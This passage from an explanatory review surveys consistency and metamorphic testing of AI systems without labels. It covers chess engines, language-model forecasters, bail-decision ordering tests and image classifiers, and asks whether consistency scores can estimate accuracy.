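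The researchers therefore tried using a genetic algorithm to search directly for failures. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scores each one by how much rotating it 180 degrees changes Leela's rating. It keeps high-scoring boards, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes such as moving one piece, and repeats this for up to 20 generations.

With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.75 occurred on 0.01% of random boards and 0.09% of boards from the first directed run, nine times as often. A second run reached about 0.2%. These percentages represent only about 5, 45 and 100 boards, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Differences above 0.05 fell from 15% of boards to about 9%. A directed search is good for finding severe failures but cannot show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

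In the work on handwritten digits, the search for violations could find images whose correct label had changed. This cannot happen with an exact symmetry. The board has no pawns however the algorithm rearranges the pieces, so the symmetry always holds and every large difference the algorithm finds is a real error.

Testers can also use a model's internal workings to search for inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only in borderline cases. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand, but unlike a chess symmetry, a paraphrase isn't guaranteed to leave the correct answer unchanged.

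### Whether an inconsistent rating is a bug

Stockfish, another leading chess program, also violates these relations, but researchers disagree about what the violations mean. An earlier study had reported many inconsistencies when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those results under the same conditions. With positions from real games and deeper searches, Stockfish was much more consistent, and for any given position the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

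They traced most of the inconsistencies to the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves, and concluded that this was a feature of its search, not a bug. That fairly describes the code, but when equivalent positions get different ratings, at least one rating is wrong, which can matter to someone who relies on it. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead and gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, which is usually decisive.

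General-purpose language models do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. No model's evaluations of the two positions were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. In many answers, the model wrongly called a rotated position illegal, often on the grounds that one side had two kings, apparently because it had misread the notation. Five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

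The ranking depended on how the researchers counted these refusals. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap between ratings, but it gave ordinary ratings to both positions in 366 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32. An average over only those pairs leaves out most of DeepSeek's failures. Across all 500 pairs, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 2.8% and DeepSeek on 1.6%.

In 223 of the pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the relation was only approximate. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that Stockfish rated about equally. They could rely on Stockfish for this because it is much stronger at chess than the language models. People testing Stockfish itself have no much stronger engine to check the pairs, so they need exact relations.

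### Four relations for forecasts

Nobody can label a forecast about 2035 today, and even the outcome will be a poor label for a single forecast. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right. Probabilities must obey certain rules whatever happens, however, and Fluri and colleagues turned these into tests. They scored each violation from 0 to 1:

- Negation: an event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1. The score is |P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|.
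- Paraphrase: different wordings A₁, A₂, … of a question should get the same forecast. The score is the largest difference |P(Aᵢ) − P(Aⱼ)|.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the order of the years, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (a perfect match).
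- Bayes' rule: P(A | B)P(B) must equal P(B | A)P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen. The score is the square root of the difference between them.

In 2023, OpenAI's models often produced strong violations (scores above 0.2):

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

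GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, which suggested that complex relations would still reveal errors after models had learned to satisfy simple ones. But the tests are not equally strict. The Bayes' rule score takes a square root, so two products of 0.30 and 0.26 are far enough apart to reach the threshold, while a negation pair has to be off by 0.20. The monotonicity test is lenient. If a model predicts that more people will have climbed Everest by 2032 than by 2036, and its other three forecasts are in order, the score is only 0.05, even though the two forecasts contradict each other.

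Fluri and colleagues also told the models to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving a model on one relation therefore may not make it more consistent in general.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten relations and criticised the earlier scores. The negation score treats forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 the same as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, since each pair misses a total of 1 by 0.1. Their alternative treats the forecasts as betting prices and calculates how much a bettor could be certain of winning. For forecasts p and q of an event and its opposite, this is:

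−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The result is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. A mistake of a few percentage points matters more near 0 or 1, where it can turn a remote possibility into an impossible one. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 tests about events up to 2028, which researchers can use without waiting for the outcomes.

### Forecasters as good as the best people

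When Fluri and colleagues ran their tests, language models were worse forecasters than people, and the experiment was practice for testing stronger systems, which now exist. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, statistically a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions. A professional's disagreement with one of the best bots is therefore, on its own, now weak evidence that the bot is wrong.

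Consistency tests don't depend on the tester being the better forecaster, but simple ones may find little in the newest models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and tested the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose X is a claim in a news report and z is whether the source is careful or careless. If a model gives a 60% probability that the source is careful, and a 90% probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless, it should give the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average.

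Nearly all the models passed simpler tests, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1. Weaker models failed most on claims with several parts and evidence described only in words. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gap mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's remained under every wording.

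Consistency is harder to achieve in forecasts of real events. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite had a mean squared error of 0.047, so their total typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. Potash's models were given all the evidence, whereas this system researched each question separately and may have found different evidence for an event than for its opposite.

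These figures also depend on whether the paired questions are opposites. Another language model wrote them, and a second check removed those it found faulty. Yuan and colleagues then read 50 approved sets for each type of relation and found no mistakes. If a share p of the approved sets were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. So up to about 6% of the sets for any one relation could still be faulty. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a forecaster with frequent, large violations, but they could account for most of the violations of a nearly consistent one.

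### A lower bound for forecasts

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the inconsistency among a model's probabilities to calculate a minimum size for its error. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a share's return the next day falling within a certain range. They then calculated the smallest ε such that changing each probability by at most ε could make the whole set consistent. The correct probabilities must be consistent, so at least one of the model's probabilities must be wrong by ε or more.

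In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. The gap is 0.0334, and spreading the correction evenly over all three numbers gives ε = 0.011. Across 15 models, the average ε ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So on a typical set of questions, Mistral gave at least one probability that was wrong by about 20 percentage points.

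Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average ε was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure. Nobody can check those forecasts against actual returns yet, but the test shows that some of them are wrong.

The result depends heavily on how testers ask the questions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as the requester's phone battery being at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and the remarks with the largest effect raised ε about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once almost eliminated the inconsistency, so testers who want to know what separate users will experience should ask each question in a separate conversation.

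### Bail decisions

Bail decisions lack labels for a different reason. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime if released. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But strict and lenient judges should agree that a suspect who would be refused bail should still be refused if their criminal record were worse.

Fluri and colleagues tested this ordering relation on GPT-3.5-turbo with the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, they made ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, which is more serious. They did not change details such as age and sex. In 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%), a worse record turned a refusal into an approval.

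Each suspect had several altered records, any of which could reveal a violation, so the share of individual comparisons that failed may be well below 5%. The researchers think the model was more consistent here than in forecasting because each case had only a few facts, to which it could apply a simple rule. The rule could still be unjust, since a model that refused bail to everyone would show no violations on this test.

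### Predictions that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Because either forecast could be right once people have heard it, two copies of the system could give opposite answers without either being wrong, and a paraphrase test would wrongly report an error.

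Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle forecasts that affect the events they predict. The problem grows with a system's influence. Testers can avoid it by asking about events that the forecast is unlikely to affect, but the forecasts that matter most to a government or a central bank may be the ones that people act on.

### What a clean result leaves open

Colour mirroring never changed Leela's rating by more than 0.75 in 400,000 positions. By the calculation Yuan and colleagues used for their question sets, the true rate of larger changes is probably below about 1 in 130,000. But this estimate applies only to middle-game positions like those in the database, and an opponent can look for unusual ones. Hu and colleagues cite research in which programs trained to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it by leading it into serious blunders.

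A system can also become consistent without becoming more accurate. Yuan and colleagues asked a language model with no special training to reconcile GPT-5.1's conflicting forecasts. The model removed every violation of the relations they tested, but the forecasts' mean squared error against the actual outcomes rose by 4%.

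## Whether consistency can estimate accuracy

Testers can use consistency to find errors, because outputs that break a true relation cannot all be right. They can also use it to estimate how accurate a model is. For example, a tester without labels might rank five models by how rarely they violate a relation, or treat a drop in violations as a sign that a model has improved.

If a model violates a relation on a fraction v of pairs, its mean error rate is at least v/2, but the actual rate also depends on how often it gets both inputs wrong. Suppose model A violates a relation on 20% of pairs in a two-class task and gets both inputs wrong on another 2%. Its mean error rate is 12%. Model B violates the relation on only 4% of pairs but gets both inputs wrong on 20%, so its mean error rate is 22%. Ranking the models by consistency would put B first, even though it is less accurate. Consistency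 can stand in for accuracy only if models with few violations also tend to get both inputs wrong on few pairs, and checking this requires labels.

### Effective invariance in image classifiers

Some of the best evidence for using consistency to estimate accuracy comes from image classifiers. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They rotated each photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and separately removed its colour. They compared each classifier's output for each altered photograph with its output for the original.

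Their score, effective invariance, takes account of the classifier's confidence as well as its answer. Let ŷ be the class it predicts for the original and p̂ the probability it gives that class. Let ŷₜ and p̂ₜ be the same quantities for the altered photograph. Then:

EI = √(p̂ · p̂ₜ) if ŷ = ŷₜ, and 0 otherwise

If a classifier answers "goldfinch" with probability 0.9 on both the original photograph and the altered one, the score is 0.9. If it still answers "goldfinch" on the altered photograph but with probability 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If its answer changes to "canary", the score is 0, however confident it was. The classifier's overall score is the average over all photographs, and calculating it requires no labels.

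Deng and colleagues then used labels to check whether classifiers with higher scores were more accurate. For scores based on rotation, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on several sets of unusual images, such as sketches and paintings. (A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rises with score exactly along a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear trend.) For scores based on removing colour, the correlation was 0.90 on the ordinary photographs and 0.94 on a set of artistic renderings.

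These correlations use a rescaled accuracy, log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the share of images the classifier gets right. The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. A high correlation on this scale means that the classifiers fall close to a curve. A tester still needs some labelled results to locate that curve, because an effective invariance of 0.6 does not mean that the classifier is right 60% of the time.

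The researchers also measured six classifiers on ImageNet-C, a family of test sets made by corrupting ImageNet photographs in different ways. For each one, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy across these test sets was above 0.9. A developer could therefore measure both for a classifier on a few labelled sets, fit a line, and use it to estimate the classifier's accuracy on a new set of corrupted photographs without labelling them.

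### Where the correlation weakens

The result depends on how the tester measures consistency. One common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two full lists of class probabilities differ. A lower divergence means more consistency, so a strong negative correlation with accuracy is a good result. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary photographs but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three harder test sets. On hard images, a classifier often spreads its probability thinly over many classes, and two such lists can be similar even when the top class has changed.

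Effective invariance also ranked the models less reliably on very hard images. On two test sets where 83 of the classifiers scored below 20%, its rank correlation with accuracy (which compares only the models' order) ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Most of the ordinary classifiers formed a loose cluster at the bottom, and the overall trend came largely from the much better models trained on more data.

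Training methods can break the pattern too. Deng and colleagues compared 14 versions of one network, each trained on artificially altered images. These versions followed the trend on two test sets but not on a third, made of photographs chosen because another classifier had got them wrong. Three versions trained on more real photographs followed the trend on all three test sets. The researchers also warn that some networks are designed to be invariant to rotation, so they could get a high rotation score without being any better at recognising what a photograph shows.

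A larger problem appears when the task changes. *ImageNet-C* varies the quality of the photographs but keeps the same classes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares results on different tasks, including classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) and retinal scans (OCTMNIST). A ResNet-18 network had similar consistency scores on both, 0.922 on the photographs and 0.930 on the scans, but its accuracy was 86.4% on the photographs and only 62.9% on the scans. A tester who used the CIFAR-10 result to infer accuracy from consistency would have overestimated the network's accuracy on the scans by more than 20 percentage points.

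On the scans, the score was also a worse guide to which model to choose. On CIFAR-10, four networks ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy. On the scans, the most consistent of six networks came fifth in accuracy, and the most accurate came fifth in consistency. The 150 ImageNet classifiers were easier to rank because they varied from very weak to very strong. The six scan networks were fairly close in accuracy, from 57% to 65%, but developers usually have to choose between models of similar quality.

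### Comparing language models

With language models, whether consistency correlates positively or negatively with accuracy can depend on which models the tester includes. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of nearly every question. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

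The researchers suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but say this doesn't explain why the models that repeat answers most are also the most often wrong. The six weakest models were probably choosing the same option every time, for example always answering "1". They came from several different developers, yet scored almost the same as each other on every benchmark (about 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%), which would be unlikely if they were guessing independently. A model that always chooses the same option is perfectly consistent under paraphrasing and right about a quarter of the time, like the constant classifier. A tester could detect this without labels by counting how often each model picks each option.

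*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every question set, with consistency scores of 0.845 to 0.888, but also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but had the highest accuracy on most of the sets.

When consistency does correlate with accuracy, general ability may explain both. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger versions were both more accurate and more stable under paraphrasing. Letting the models reason at length before answering also improved both. In such comparisons, a consistency score mostly shows which model is more capable, which a tester could often learn from the model's size or existing benchmark results. The score would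 be more useful if it could distinguish between models of similar ability.

In Ding's experiment with repeated samples, the more consistent model was no more accurate on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But the most common answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini.

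### Predicting which answers are right

A tester may also want to know which of one model's answers to trust. Most evidence on this comes from repeating the same input, so it bears only indirectly on metamorphic tests. In Ding's experiment, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options per question. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement may have been more informative on AIME because wrong answers can vary more there.

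The correlation between consistency and accuracy varies greatly between models. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) tested models on cancer-treatment guidelines, measuring how consistently each model repeated its prediction and how accurate the prediction was. For one measure of accuracy, the correlation was 0.93 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 0.48 for GPT-5 with high reasoning and −0.65 for DeepSeek-R1. A tester who finds a correlation for one model therefore cannot assume that it holds for another, or even for the same model on a different setting.

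Within a single model, consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because inputs vary in difficulty, and a model tends to answer easy questions both correctly and consistently. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined this by running four language-model agents several times on each of 200 tasks and counting how many different sequences of actions they took. Across all the tasks, all four agents were right more often on those where they behaved consistently. But on the 36 hardest tasks, three of the four were right more often where they behaved inconsistently. This sample is small, but hard tasks are where a tester would most want a warning.

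### The TruthfulQA result

Raj, Gupta and colleagues concluded in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) that consistency and accuracy are independent. They paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and grouped each model's answers by meaning. They counted a model as consistent if most of its answers fell into one group. For text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, the correlation between consistency and one measure of accuracy was only 0.11.

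The correlation with the paper's other measure of accuracy, however, was 0.44. Both measures scored how similar an answer was to a reference text, one by counting shared words and the other with a trained model. Their correlation with each other was only 0.41, so at least one of them must have been a poor measure of whether the answers were true. Errors in measuring accuracy usually weaken its measured correlation with anything else. The study is therefore good evidence that consistency was a poor substitute for these two scores, but only weak evidence that consistency is unrelated to truth.

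TruthfulQA is also a benchmark on which more capable models can score worse. In the OPT family of models, the version with 6.7 billion parameters was far more consistent than the one with 125 million, but less accurate on both measures. The larger version may have repeated popular misconceptions, while the smaller one may have produced different nonsense each time.

### The profit a trader could guarantee

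For forecasts, Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee if the probabilities were prices in a betting market. In this market, each trade changes the price, because at fixed prices a trader could repeat a winning bet forever and any inconsistency would yield unlimited profit. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b receives log b − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it does not. A negative amount means the trader pays.

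Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q. The trader moves the prices to t and 1 − t, which add up to 1. The total profit from both trades is:

- 2 log t − log p − log(1 − q) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − t) − log(1 − p) − log q if it does not

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of these two amounts. Raising t increases the first and reduces the second, so the guarantee is largest when they are equal. Solving for t gives:

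t = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Putting this value back into either line gives the negation score, which is −2 times the logarithm of the denominator of t. Here are the trader's new prices for the two pairs of forecasts that the 2023 negation score treats as equally inconsistent:

| Event | Opposite | Trader's new prices | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.010 |
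| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.057 |

The second profit is nearly six times the first because the logarithm changes quickly near 0. All relations are scored in the same unit, so testers can add or average scores across relations, which they could not sensibly do with the 2023 forecasting checks. Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from the first pair in the table. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of its negation tests.

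The profit also measures error. A standard way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader's profit equals the improvement in the total of these scores from switching to the new prices. A profit of 0.057 therefore means that another pair of forecasts would have scored better by 0.057 in total, whichever way the event turned out. It does not measure how far the new pair would still be from the best possible forecasts.

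### Which relations predict forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 written from news articles, all with known outcomes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

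Lower is better for both the Brier score and the trader's profit, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate:

| Relation | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Two events both happening | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
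| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten relations together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability relation requires P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B). If a forecaster gives a politician a 50% chance of being nominated and a 60% chance of winning the election if nominated, it should give a 30% chance that both happen. Violations of this rule tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. For negation, the correlation was positive on one set and negative on the other.

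These figures come from a study of only 15 forecasters, built from eight language models with different prompts, and the researchers excluded any that did worse than guessing. Even if the remaining 14 or so had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.10 to 0.86 for a correlation of 0.60, and about −0.75 to 0.21 for a correlation of −0.36. The negative result for negation could therefore be chance. The highest correlation among the ten relations is also likely to be partly luck, although luck is a less likely explanation for conditional probability, which had strong results on both question sets.

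General ability may again account for part of the pattern. To check this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency score had only slightly higher correlations, 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional probability check had much higher correlations than the exam, so it may measure an aspect of forecasting skill that the exam does not.

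### Answering 50% to everything

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation test, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the paraphrase test, because its answer never changes. It also passes the total-probability test, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Paleka and colleagues use this example to warn that a bad forecaster could satisfy a few relations even if its forecasts contain no information about the world.

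This forecaster passes seven of the ten relations. It fails both conditional-probability tests, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it still answers 0.5 for the two events together. It also fails a test that requires the chance of at least one of two events to equal the chance of the first plus the chance that only the second happens. On the news questions, these three relations had the highest correlations with accuracy, perhaps because a forecaster cannot satisfy them just by staying close to 50%. A tester who wants to use consistency to estimate accuracy should therefore prefer relations that a constant answer violates.

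### Making a forecaster more consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the program writes a related one, asks a language model to forecast both, and replaces the original forecast with the trader's new price. If the model's forecasts were 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, the program would answer 0.45 for the event. It can then repeat the procedure on its corrected forecasts.

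The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the underlying model and applied up to four rounds of correction. The table gives the average guaranteed profit for several relations, and the Brier score, on news questions after the fourth round. Lower is better throughout:

| Relation used for correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional probability | All ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
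| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it doubled the conditional-probability violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrases or total probability made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The researchers concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on relations it had not used.

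The trader's prices always improve the total score of the two forecasts, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. With the earlier forecasts of 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its opposite, if the event happens, changing the first to 0.45 makes it worse, while changing the second to 0.55 makes it better by slightly more. If a model is usually worse at forecasting the opposite of an event than the event itself, combining the two will tend to make the forecast for the event worse.

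That may be what happened with negation. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites.

### Training for consistency and accuracy together

Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a second model to identify which of several conflicting forecasts to rely on. For each question, they collected GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took the whole group as input and produced new forecasts. They trained it to match known outcomes, obey the relations, and stay close to the original forecasts, giving the three goals about equal weight.

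On 1,587 later questions, the new forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% lower than the originals, and violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the relation. This shows that developers can improve consistency and accuracy at the same time. To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and also tried simpler alternatives:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 1 | Change in violations of order |
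|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training goal for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes every violation | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the consistency goal made little difference to accuracy, since the gap between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance. When the reasoning was removed, the forecasts stayed almost as consistent but lost most of the gain in accuracy. That gain therefore came mainly from training on outcomes and weighing the evidence behind each forecast.

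The last method in the table shows why consistency alone adds so little. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The numbers alone cannot show which case applies, but the reasoning behind the forecasts might, for example if it shows that one relied on an old poll.

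Ranking these five methods by their violations would also mislead a developer about their accuracy. The perfectly consistent forecasts were among the least accurate, and the most accurate method, with the lowest Brier score, ranked fourth for consistency on sums and last on order. Training on outcomes and evidence removed about half of the sum violations even without a consistency goal, but forcing the original forecasts to be consistent achieved less than a third of the available gain in accuracy.
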